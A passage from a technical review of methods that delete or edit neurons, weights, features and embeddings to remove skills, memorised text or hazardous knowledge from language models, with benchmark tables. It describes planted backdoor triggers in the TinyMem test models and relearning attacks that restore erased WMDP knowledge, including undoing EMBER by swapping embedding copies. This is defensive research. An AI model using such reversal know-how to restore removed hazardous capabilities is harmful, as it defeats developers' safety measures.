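First they run the model on both sets of text and record each neuron's mean and standard deviation, μ_f and σ_f on the forget set and μ_r and σ_r on the retain set. They measure the number v that a neuron computes just before its activation function, the step that turns most negative values into something close to zero. During use, they calculate how likely v would be under a bell curve for each set. If the forget curve fits better, they usually replace v with

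v′ = μ_r − σ_r × (v − μ_f) / σ_f

Suppose a neuron has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 on code, the skill to be removed, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on mathematics. A value of 5 is typical for code but very unusual for mathematics. It is one standard deviation above the code mean, so the method replaces it with 0.5, which is one standard deviation below the mathematics mean. The method deliberately switches to the other side of the mean to penalize the unwanted skill further. It makes the replacement with probability p_f / (p_r + p_f), where p_f and p_r are the heights of the code and mathematics curves at the neuron's original value v. In this example, the probability is almost 1.

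Neuron Adjust succeeded in the Python and mathematics case, where selective pruning had failed. It was less precise with human languages. In Llama 3 8B, it could remove English, Spanish or Hindi fairly cleanly, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also damaged at least one other language. The reported figures are the best of three runs, so typical results were probably somewhat worse.

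The same paper proposes a second method, Key Space Detection, which draws a box around the activations typical of a skill and replaces the answer with an error message whenever the model's activations fall inside it. This method doesn't alter neurons. For most of the skills tested, it lowered scores on the target skill by more than 80% and other scores by less than 10%. The removal is more precise but less permanent. Both methods run alongside the model and leave its weights unchanged, so they can't replace deletion for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the add-on.

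Other researchers have tried to remove particular texts or private details instead of skills. DEPN, a method from 2023, looks for "privacy neurons", the neurons a model relies on to produce something like a person's phone number. According to *Decoupling Memories, Muting Neurons* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), this kind of search raises the activations from zero to their normal values in small steps and adds up the gradients at each step. The method then sets the activations of neurons with large totals to zero. Adding up many steps catches neurons that a single gradient would miss, such as those whose effect has levelled off at their normal activation. But the search needs many gradient calculations for every token, and it is designed for single names and numbers, not whole passages.

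Hou and colleagues propose muting as an alternative. They multiply each feed-forward neuron's activation by a mask value between 0 and 1 and train only these mask values, with all the model's weights frozen. The training has three aims:

- make the target text harder to predict,
- keep predictions unchanged on altered copies of that text, in which another language model, BERT, has replaced the words,
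- and mute as few neurons as possible.

The altered copies serve as a retain set. They keep much of the grammar and general style of the original but not its specific content, so the training favors keeping neurons that handle grammar. This helps a developer who no longer has the original training data.

The method mutes about 1% of the feed-forward neurons, most of them only partly. The developer can make the change permanent by multiplying a neuron's output weights by its mask value, which has exactly the same effect as scaling its activation.

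Hou and colleagues tested muting on 32 passages of 200 tokens each that the GPT-Neo models had memorised. In the 2.7-billion-weight version, average perplexity on two collections of ordinary text was 16.5 after muting and 341 after zeroing the neurons found by the gradient search. Muting did much less damage, but the two methods differ both in how they find neurons and in what they do to them. Zeroing the neurons that the mask had found would have shown how much of the improvement comes from turning neurons down instead of off.

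The effect of muting neurons also depended on their layer. In the model with 1.3 billion weights, muting the selected neurons in the first ten layers lowered accuracy on the target text by only 2.26%, while muting those in later layers lowered it by 55.03%. But the mask had selected more neurons in the early layers, so many of the neurons it selected had little effect on accuracy.

### Choosing weights to retrain

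A developer can also use importance scores to decide which weights to train further, without deleting any. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, give each weight θᵢ the score

Sᵢ = θᵢ × ∂ℓ_f/∂θᵢ − (1/γ) × ∂ℓ_r/∂θᵢ × ∂ℓ_f/∂θᵢ

where ℓ_f is the loss on the forget set, ℓ_r the loss on the retain set, and ∂ℓ/∂θᵢ the rate at which a loss changes with the weight. The first term estimates how much shrinking the weight would affect the forget set. The second adjusts for the retain set, and γ sets the strength of that adjustment. WAGLE then applies an ordinary unlearning method to the weights with the largest scores, positive or negative, and freezes the others.

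The table shows its effect on two such methods in Zephyr-7B. GradDiff raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, and NPO is similar but uses a more stable forget loss. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and lower is better for the two WMDP columns.

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.9 | 44.0 | 58.2 |
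| GradDiff, all weights | 33.9 | 34.8 | 44.6 |
| GradDiff with WAGLE | 32.2 | 30.4 | 55.3 |
| NPO, all weights | 33.2 | 29.4 | 37.5 |
| NPO with WAGLE | 30.2 | 29.2 | 50.3 |

WAGLE removed slightly more hazardous knowledge and preserved far more general knowledge. It worked best when it selected 80–95% of the weights, so its benefit comes from protecting the remaining weights, not from locating a small store of hazardous knowledge. Which weights it protects also matters. In a separate test on invented authors, models trained with NPO averaged 62% on material they should remember when WAGLE chose the weights, and 42% when the weights were chosen at random.

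The score also needs tuning. Jia and colleagues set γ to a millionth for two tasks and to a million for another. The choice of unlearning method can matter more than the choice of weights. In the same model, CUT, the method published with WMDP, reduced scores on both hazardous subjects further and kept MMLU at 57.0%.

### Comparing methods on memorised text

These studies used different models, targets and tests, so their numbers don't show which method is best. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) directly compared 17 methods on one narrow task, stopping a model from reciting text it has memorised. A passage counts as memorised if the model, given its beginning, reproduces the rest exactly.

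TinyMem is a set of small models with known memories, built for quick experiments. Their training data contains two kinds of planted artefact. "Noise" means random changes to a few passages, which a model can reproduce only by memorising them. A "backdoor" is a trigger phrase after which the text always continues with the same token. Three of the 17 methods work during training, three train the finished model further, and eleven delete neurons or single weights.

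In a four-layer language model, all five methods that delete whole neurons left the backdoor working 100% of the time. Of the eleven deletion methods, only BalancedSubnet, which trains an on-off mask over individual weights, removed it completely. Training rewards the mask for switching off weights needed for the memorised text and penalises it for switching off weights needed for other text. Subnet, which is similar but lacks the penalty, left the backdoor working 97% of the time and raised perplexity from 63 to 110, whereas BalancedSubnet raised it to 72.

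The researchers then used Pythia 6.9B, a full-sized model that could recite 89% of a set of passages. The table shows six of the eight methods they tried.

| Pythia 6.9B | What it deletes | Passages recited (%) | Perplexity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | – | 89.3 | 19.5 | – |
| Slimming | Neurons | 58.0 | 20.1 | 6 seconds |
| Hard Concrete | Neurons | 13.7 | 27.0 | 58 seconds |
| Activations | Neurons | 7.1 | 25.5 | 21 seconds |
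| Greedy | Weights | 1.4 | 34.6 | 10 hours |
| Subnet | Weights | 3.2 | 29.4 | 7 minutes |
| BalancedSubnet | Weights | 6.5 | 22.7 | 4 minutes |

Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that deleting weights removes more memorised text than deleting neurons, and that BalancedSubnet offers the best balance between removing text and preserving the model's performance. The second conclusion is safer, because deleting neurons chosen simply by their activations removed almost as much text as BalancedSubnet but increased perplexity about twice as much.

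They also reject further training, but only because it is too slow. In the small language models, continuing to train on clean text removed both kinds of artefact completely and lowered perplexity. It took four times as long as BalancedSubnet for the backdoor and about 40 times as long for the noise. They didn't try it on Pythia.

### Deleting by curvature

BalancedSubnet needs examples of the text it should remove, and it may miss memorised text that its examples don't cover. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, looked for a property that memorised text has in common. Their paper, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, uses the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move in a given direction (a particular combination of changes to many weights).

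For a single memorised passage, some directions have high curvature because exact recall breaks easily. These directions differ from passage to passage, so their curvature is mostly low when averaged over a large amount of text, while directions that the model uses on all kinds of text keep their high curvature. Low average curvature is therefore a sign that the model uses a direction for only a few passages.

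Calculating the curvature exactly is impossible for a large model, so Merullo and colleagues used an established approximation called K-FAC. For a weight matrix W, it needs only two summaries. A is the average of aaᵀ, where a is the vector of inputs to the matrix, and G is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss at its output. The method then has four steps:

1. Find the eigenvectors of both summaries, which are their natural axes. Call them uᵢ for G, with strengths (eigenvalues) λᵢ, and vⱼ for A, with strengths μⱼ.
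2. Split W into components, one for each pair of axes. The size of a component is Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ, and its curvature is λᵢμⱼ.
3. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total.
4. Set the rest to zero and rebuild the matrix as the sum of the remaining Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ.

Suppose G has strengths 4 and 1, and A has strengths 3 and 1. The four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, for a total of 20. If the chosen share is 60%, only the first component is kept. The other three are removed, although they make up only 40% of the curvature. Unlike pruning, removing components changes nearly every weight in the matrix a little and need not set any to zero.

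The researchers applied this to OLMo-2 7B, keeping 60% of the curvature in two feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. They tested it on passages from the training data and on famous historical quotations, which had not been used to tune either this method or BalancedSubnet. The table shows the share the model still recited word for word.

| OLMo-2 7B | Training passages (%) | Quotations (%) | Perplexity |
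|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.6 |
| Small singular values removed | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| Low curvature removed | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.8 |

BalancedSubnet did well at removing passages like its examples but left most of the quotations intact. The curvature method removed most of both. A much simpler method, which drops the smallest components of a matrix (its small singular values) without using any text, also removed most of both. The curvature method had a clearer advantage over this simpler method in a model with one billion weights, where 28% of the quotations survived instead of 40%. In that model, however, BalancedSubnet had the lowest perplexity of the three. The curvature method also relies on examples to some extent, because the researchers used memorised passages to decide which layers to edit.

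Besides losing verbatim text, the model kept only 66–74% of its original accuracy on arithmetic and 74–86% on questions it had to answer from memory. It kept 93–99% on questions that came with a source text containing the answer, and 95–106% on tests of logical reasoning. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original, but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

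Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on naming companies' chief executives but hardly changed on naming countries' largest cities. This makes sense if the method deletes whatever the model seldom uses. Rarely mentioned facts and memorised passages both depend on directions that matter for little else, so curvature can't separate them. Someone who wants a model to stop reciting copyrighted books but still know who runs a company would have to combine curvature with examples of what to keep.

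Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have fully removed the memorised text, and expect that further training could bring some of it back.

### Deciding when to stop

In all of these methods, someone has to choose how much to delete. Pochinkov and Schoots deleted everything to map the whole trade-off. For practical use, they suggest setting either a maximum acceptable drop in accuracy on the retain set or a minimum required drop on the forget set, and stopping when it is reached. In OPT-6.7B, a 5% limit on the retain set drop would have stopped the pruning while the model kept most of its accuracy on code. Li, Sun and Weng found no automatic way to set the strength of their methods.

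Memorised text has a natural stopping point, which is when the model predicts the target passages no better than text it has never seen. Hou and colleagues calculate that level from 10,000 passages that were not in the training data, and stop when every target passage falls below it. Deleting more would only add damage, and unusually poor predictions on a passage could even reveal that someone tried to erase it.

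A skill has no such reference text, because even a model that never learned to program would predict some tokens of a program correctly. The target has to come from the task, such as 25% on four-option questions or no working programs out of 100. Next-token accuracy can badly understate the loss. Suppose a model predicts 70% of code tokens correctly and pruning reduces this by 35%, to about 46%. If errors were independent, its chance of getting ten tokens in a row right would fall from 2.8% to 0.04%. A seemingly modest drop in token accuracy could therefore stop the model from writing working programs.

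The text used to choose the stopping point shouldn't also serve as the final test. After BalancedSubnet, OLMo-2 7B still recited only 6% of passages like the method's own examples, but testing it on the quotations showed that much of the memorized text remained. The same applies to the retain set. After the curvature edit, a developer who tested only logical reasoning would have seen almost no damage and could have gone on deleting.

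It also helps to delete only a few neurons per round and save a copy of the model after each one. Llama 2 7B went from nearly undamaged to useless in a single round, and a developer without a copy from the previous round would have had to start again. If no round meets both limits, the method can't remove that skill from that model without too much damage.

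## Removing one concept from weights that carry many

A neuron that helps a model write about guns may also help it write about hunting. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Knowledge Microscope* that neurons have to be shared because a model learns more facts than it has neurons. For example, Google trained Gemma 2 2B, which has about 240,000 feed-forward neurons, on roughly two trillion tokens. Deleting or muting a shared neuron affects all of its concepts. A more precise edit would subtract only the part of the neuron's output weights that belongs to the target concept.

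### Subtracting a direction

Suppose the residual stream has two entries and a neuron's output weights are v = (7, 1). Suppose also that the model represents Harry Potter by the direction u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The dot product v · u = 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5 measures how far v points along u. The component of v in that direction is 5u = (3, 4), and subtracting it gives

v′ = v − (v · u)u = (7, 1) − (3, 4) = (4, −3)

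The neuron now writes nothing along u, because 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0, and what it writes at right angles to u is unchanged. Zeroing a single weight can't do this, because both weights contribute to Harry Potter. Setting the 7 to zero would leave some of that contribution in place and ruin the rest of what the neuron writes.

The subtraction leaves the neuron's other concepts intact only if their directions are at right angles to the target's. A model has more concepts than its residual stream has entries, so some of their directions must overlap. Suppose the neuron also writes the concept of fantasy novels in general, with direction w = (1, 0). Then v = 1.25u + 6.25w, and only 1.25u belongs to Harry Potter. The projection removed 5u, and the extra 3.75u came from the fantasy-novel part, 6.25w. To avoid this, a method has to split the vector into its concepts before subtracting, and nobody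 knows their directions in advance.

### Learning the directions

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns such directions from a model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list a, and its decoder rebuilds the original from that list:

a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

The function σ sets most entries of a to zero. Training minimises ‖ĥ − h‖² + λ‖a‖₁, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises many or large nonzero entries in a. Each entry of a is called a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. Since only a few features can be active at once, many come to represent something specific, such as baseball.

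The simplest way to use a feature is to change it at run time. The researcher encodes the activation, sets the feature to zero or a negative value, and passes the rebuilt activation to the next layer. Chen and colleagues found that disabling one residual-stream feature this way lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 60%, roughly three times as much as disabling one neuron. But this leaves the weights unchanged, so Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, consider run-time methods ineffective for open-weight models.

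Chen and colleagues' own removal method, FeatureErase, does change the weights. The decoder gives each feature one number per neuron, and FeatureErase zeroes output weights of the neurons where that number is above 0.1 in absolute value. According to the paper, it zeroes only selected weights, but the published formulas don't make clear which ones. They use the feature's index as the row of the weight matrix, although there are 36,864 features and only 2,304 rows. The last formula appears to zero all of a neuron's output weights. If the code does that too, FeatureErase still deletes whole neurons and improves only how they are chosen.

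To test FeatureErase, researchers trained Gemma 2 2B on 1,500 invented phone numbers, home addresses and email addresses, then tried to erase them. After FeatureErase, the model failed on 81% of questions about these details, compared with 62% after ordinary neuron deletion. When the questions were reworded, it failed on 77% after FeatureErase and 25% after neuron deletion. It still answered 60% of unrelated questions correctly after FeatureErase, compared with 19% after neuron deletion. The model had learned the invented details in a short extra round of training, so they may be easier to erase than facts that appeared many times in its original training.

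### Rewriting a neuron's output weights

PISCES, from Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, comes closer to the subtraction above. It has five steps:

1. Take a sparse autoencoder trained on the output of a feed-forward block. That output is a weighted sum of the neurons' output weights, so the same encoder can split each neuron's weights into features.
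2. Find the features that belong to the target. Multiplying a feature's direction by the model's final matrix shows which tokens it makes more or less likely. For Greek culture, the researchers started from "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens" and added close variants automatically. They kept a feature whose tokens were all forms of "Greek" and rejected one that mixed "Greece" with "Italians" and "Egyptians".
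3. Choose the neurons in which a target feature is strong compared with its highest value in any neuron. Rebuilding a vector introduces small errors, so editing every neuron would do needless damage.
4. Set the target feature to −μ times that highest value.
5. Rebuild the output weights with the decoder and write them back into the model.

The fourth step goes well beyond subtraction, since the researchers tried values of μ from 4 to 50. Suppose the example's 1.25u for Harry Potter is the highest value in any neuron. With μ = 4, the method changes it to −5u, and the output weights become (3.25, −4). The neuron then pushes the model away from Harry Potter whenever it is active.

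Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts, including golf, uranium and Harry Potter, from two models. They compared PISCES with four other methods. MEMIT and AlphaEdit edit individual facts, ELM trains the model to treat the target like a harmless concept, and RMU is another name for CUT. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the unedited model's. "Similar topics" includes questions about *The Lord of the Rings* when Harry Potter was erased. For the last column, they trained the edited model on text about the concept that didn't contain the answers to the test questions.

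| Model | Method | Target | Similar topics | MMLU | Target after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| | AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 79.5 |
| | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| | AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |
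| | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

In Llama, PISCES and RMU perform almost equally well before relearning. PISCES does much better afterward, though the model still regains about two-thirds of its original accuracy. In Gemma, MEMIT resists relearning as well as PISCES does, but it also destroys much of the model's general knowledge.

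The results varied widely between concepts. In Gemma, accuracy on golf fell to 3.8% of the original, but relearning brought it back to 76.9%. Accuracy on uranium fell only to 36.8%, because the autoencoder had features for nuclear matters in general but none for uranium itself. PISCES reduced accuracy on guns to 8%, but accuracy on similar topics fell to 64.5% and MMLU to 84.9%. Guns had the most target features, 17, and removing concepts with more features tended to damage general knowledge more, probably because the reconstruction errors add up.

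### Training the model to stop using a feature

CRISP uses a sparse autoencoder to choose its target, then changes the weights by further training. Ashuach and colleagues run the model on a forget set and a retain set. They list the features that are active on many more tokens of the forget set, then keep those with a high ratio of total activation on the forget set to that on the retain set. Pochinkov and Schoots used nearly the same ratio to choose neurons.

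The training uses LoRA to lower the activations of the chosen features on the forget set while keeping the residual stream close to its original values on the retain set. It also aims to preserve the final layer's output on 20 harmless sentences about the target subject, so that the model can still write sensibly about it. The finished model doesn't need the autoencoder.

The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly after the hazardous biology in WMDP was removed. "Ordinary biology" means the high-school and college biology questions in MMLU. For each method, the researchers tried 200 settings and picked the best one using separate questions.

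| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: WMDP biology | Llama 3.1 8B: ordinary biology | Llama 3.1 8B: MMLU | Gemma 2 2B: WMDP biology | Gemma 2 2B: ordinary biology | Gemma 2 2B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 |
| ELM | 41.4 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 27.8 | 40.5 | 35.8 |
| RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 |

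CRISP preserved ordinary biology knowledge best in both models, and its output was more readable. When the models were asked to continue a sentence about viruses needing host cells, the RMU model produced a string of small words, while the CRISP model described how viruses use proteins. CRISP's advantage was smaller on cybersecurity. It lowered Llama's score from 41.0% to 29.4%, compared with 33.7% for RMU, but it also lowered the MMLU score by 2.3 points, which RMU left unchanged.

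Some features mixed unrelated concepts. One that an automatic labelling tool had linked to flowers was also active on text about viral replication, and another, supposedly about financial crises, responded to poisoning and terrorism. Sparse autoencoder features can therefore have the same problem as neurons, though perhaps to a lesser degree.

### Editing the token embeddings

None of these methods change the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer processes them. Erasing Harry Potter from the feed-forward blocks still leaves the embeddings for "Hogwarts" and "Voldemort" with a direction in common. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspected that such leftovers make relearning easier because further training can build on them.

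Their method, EMBER, is an addition to other methods. For each concept, they collected 300 sentences about it and 300 neutral ones from Wikipedia and took the embeddings of all the tokens in them. They then approximated this table as a product of two matrices. One holds 100 directions for Gemma or 200 for Llama, and the other records how much of each direction a token contains. Only the largest 1% of the entries for each direction are kept, so each direction belongs to a small group of tokens. EMBER selects directions that are at least twice as strong in the concept's tokens as in neutral ones, and another language model checks that the tokens really fit the concept. The edit to a token's embedding e is

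e ← e − δ Σ Yᵢ zᵢ

where the zᵢ are the selected directions, Yᵢ is the amount of each in the token, and δ is the strength. A strength of 1 subtracts exactly the component that the method found. As with PISCES, the researchers often got better results by going further, and erasure improved rapidly up to a strength of about 50.

The tests covered 18 concepts with four-option questions, and all figures are percentages of correct answers. The last row of the table shows results for EMBER combined with SNMF, a related method that factorises the activations of feed-forward neurons and projects the target concept's directions out of the neurons' input and output weights.

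| Method | Gemma: target | Gemma: similar topics | Gemma: target after relearning | Llama: target | Llama: similar topics | Llama: target after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 73.3 | 89.2 | – | 84.4 | 92.4 | – |
| RMU | 43.4 | 72.4 | 56 | 22.8 | 78.0 | 70 |
| RMU + EMBER | 29.9 | 80.8 | 47 | 22.2 | 81.6 | 47 |
| CRISP | 32.9 | 70.9 | 55 | 36.9 | 76.6 | 76 |
| CRISP + EMBER | 29.2 | 82.0 | 42 | 26.9 | 79.2 | 52 |
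| SNMF + EMBER | 37.7 | 77.8 | about 44 | 29.1 | 76.4 | 35 |

The best evidence for the researchers' suspicion comes from RMU in Llama. Adding EMBER to RMU barely changed the score right after erasure, but it lowered accuracy after relearning from 70% to 47%. The choice of direction also matters. EMBER alone lowered Llama's accuracy on the target to 45.8%, while adding random noise to the same tokens' embeddings lowered it only to 76.9%.

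EMBER edited between 22 and 174 tokens per concept. After SNMF and EMBER erased Harry Potter from Gemma, the model could still describe Prince Harry, but when asked for the main character in *Harry Potter*, it requested more context. Erasure did more damage to tokens that rarely occur outside the concept. With Valentine's Day erased, Llama could describe the scent of a rose but fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film.

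Suslik, who also worked on PISCES, and colleagues found a weakness in that method as well. On eight of the concepts, PISCES cut accuracy on open questions to 6.5% in Gemma and 5.3% in Llama, but the models still got 60.5% and 51.5% of the four-option questions right, picking out answers that they no longer produced. This would be expected if pushing a feature far below zero mostly blocks the concept's words from the output. Adding EMBER lowered the four-option scores to 37.0% and 33.5%.

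An attacker can undo EMBER's edits in models like Gemma, which use the same table to read and predict tokens. EMBER edits only the copy used for reading, because even small changes to the other copy badly damaged the generated text. An attacker who knows this can replace the edited copy with the intact one. The edits also cover only English tokens, so the concept may still be accessible in other languages.

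### Keeping shared directions out of the update

The methods described so far look for what is specific to the target. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, instead look for what the target shares with other text and protect it. The weight changes they calculated for unlearning that the capital of France is Paris also unlearned, 84% as strongly, that the capital of Spain is Madrid.

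Unlearning a sentence about France can also weaken a neuron's response to one about Spain, because the change to the neuron's input weights is proportional to the activations that enter it. Suppose these activations are (10, 5) for the sentence about France and (6, 8) for the one about Spain, and the unlearning step subtracts a tenth of the France activations from the input weights. The neuron's response to the sentence about France falls by 0.1 × (10 × 10 + 5 × 5) = 12.5. Its response to the sentence about Spain falls by 0.1 × (10 × 6 + 5 × 8) = 10, or 80% as much.

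Now let the direction (0.6, 0.8) represent what the two sentences share. Projecting it out of (10, 5) leaves (4, −3). When the update uses this vector, the response to the French sentence falls by 2.5 and the response to the Spanish one doesn't change. This is the same operation as in the Harry Potter example, used here to remove the shared part from the update rather than the target from the weights.

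CIR finds the shared directions by taking the average activation on the forget set and the 24 directions in which the activations vary most. It does the same for the gradients, with 36 directions. It projects all of these out before calculating the weight changes. Sondej and Yang also exclude the marker at the start of the text, because changing the model's activations there disrupts every text. This fits the finding that many models rely on massive activations at the first token.

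The researchers tested CIR on Llama 3.1 8B, using the facts behind 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. They stopped unlearning when the loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%. They then trained the model on 80% of the facts for 100 passes and tested it on the other 20%. The drop in accuracy that remained after this training was 80 times as large as with Circuit Breakers in biology and 30 times as large in cybersecurity. Circuit Breakers was the best of the earlier methods tested, and the researchers had let it raise the loss by 3%.

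The ratios are so large partly because the effect of Circuit Breakers almost disappeared during relearning, and they don't mean that CIR removed all the knowledge. A version of CIR that didn't train on a retain set still scored 51% in biology and 41% in cybersecurity after the attack. Some of that accuracy may come from guessing. Among the cybersecurity questions on which relearning raised accuracy, the correct answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the other questions.

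Sondej and Yang also suggest why most unlearning is easy to undo. In their experiments, unlearning usually lasted if it happened before the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%, but later unlearning was usually reversible. They think the later changes mostly damage general representations, which an attacker can repair with almost any text on the subject. Letting CIR raise the loss by 1% added little resistance to relearning.

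### What the methods need and what they spare

All five methods change the weights permanently, but they differ in what a developer must prepare.

| Method | What must be trained first | How the developer names the target |
|---|---|---|
| FeatureErase | Sparse autoencoders on the feed-forward layers | Questions with known answers |
| PISCES | Sparse autoencoders on the feed-forward outputs | A few words, then a short manual check |
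| CRISP | Sparse autoencoders on the residual stream | Texts about the target and texts to retain |
| EMBER | Nothing, but it needs a quick factorisation for each concept | Sentences about the target and neutral sentences |
| CIR | Nothing | Sentences that state the facts to remove |

Most of these experiments use Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 because researchers have published sparse autoencoders for both. With the autoencoders already trained, PISCES needs less than a fifth of RMU's computation in Gemma and about a tenth in Llama. For another model, the developer would have to train autoencoders first, and a concept without a clear feature would still be hard to erase. EMBER's factorisation takes 7 to 18 seconds per concept, and CIR takes less than three seconds per fact on one graphics processor.

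CIR has the most exact target, but the developer has to write out the facts, and covering all hazardous biology would take far more facts than the test used. PISCES and EMBER can target a whole concept without a list of facts, so they depend more on whether the model represents that concept separately from related ones.

The effect on closely related knowledge depends on the retain set as well as on the method. CRISP lowered Llama's score on ordinary biology by only 2.7 points in the CRISP paper's tests, but in the EMBER study it lowered the same model's score on topics similar to the target by 15.8 points. One likely reason is that the CRISP paper's retain set consisted of general biology, while EMBER's was a random sample of Wikipedia and contained little about topics related to the target. A developer who wants to remove virology but keep immunology should therefore include plenty of immunology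 in the retain set.

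## What else the cut damages, and why

Deleting part of a model often damages things the developer wanted to keep, and sometimes fails to remove the target. This happens partly because a single neuron can serve several topics, and partly because dozens or hundreds of neurons can contribute to the same fact, so a developer has to disable many of them before the model gets it wrong. The remaining parts can also make up for a deleted one, so the cut achieves less than expected.

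### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) used it as an example of why neurons are hard to interpret. In a small language model, Anthropic also found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

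The usual explanation is superposition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes this as a network representing more concepts than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, which works as long as few of the concepts occur at once. The post also notes that neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons, and the difference matters for deletion.

Suppose a network has two neurons and represents a cat by the activations (0.8, 0.6) and a car by (−0.6, 0.8). Each concept uses both neurons, so deleting either neuron damages both concepts. But the two directions are at right angles, so a developer who knows them can remove the cat direction without affecting the car direction. This example doesn't involve superposition, because the network has as many neurons as concepts.

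Suppose the network also represents boats as (1, 0). With only two neurons, a third direction can't be at right angles to both of the others. Subtracting the cat direction changes the boat vector to (0.36, −0.48), which is weaker and points exactly opposite to the car vector. No linear edit can remove cats and leave both cars and boats unchanged. In a real model, with thousands of dimensions, each overlap is much smaller, but there are many more of them.

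Superposition also affects the connections between concepts. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from Transformer Circuits Thread, examines a one-layer model with 2.9 million weights. It calculates how strongly each token, position or learned feature directly influences the features and output tokens it connects to. These "virtual weights" number about 331 million, over a hundred times as many as the real ones. The output token that "IN" promotes most strongly is "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. A strong connection may therefore be a side effect of fitting so many connections into so few weights, in which case deleting it would do no harm.

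The researchers could remove the least effective 70% of the virtual weights while adding only 0.01 nats to the loss, but the helpful virtual weights still outnumbered the real weights. Some of them must therefore share real weights, so deleting a real weight will often disturb several useful connections at once.

### The case for readable neurons

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still gives superposition as a cause of polysemantic neurons. Researchers at Goodfire had already begun to dispute this. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation even for InceptionV1.

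When Cammarata first studied that network, almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. Cammarata then retrained it with newer architectural features, keeping the size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but these neurons did not mix unrelated things.

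For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles", and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Most apparent mixtures seem to come from neurons that start detecting neighbouring concepts during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

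As noted in the essay, these percentages depend on the chosen cutoff. A neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly on steam engines and voyages in general. If most neurons are like this, deleting one would mainly damage subjects close to the target, which is easier to anticipate than damage to arbitrary subjects.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in more detail in the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They found that most neurons have either a single role or one role whose effect far outweighs that of the others. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron studied, and another model used the descriptions to predict whether the neuron would activate in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado, for example,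 is occasionally used for tornadoes.

The researchers also disabled the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the experts, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. This doesn't mean a developer could delete 92.2% of the neurons, because the researchers selected the weakest activations separately for each token, and a neuron that is almost inactive on one token may be essential on the next.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to neurons, as Goodfire did. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that explaining a model's behaviour takes no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. If this holds for the knowledge developers want to remove, they may not need to train an autoencoder first.

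### One neuron, two facts

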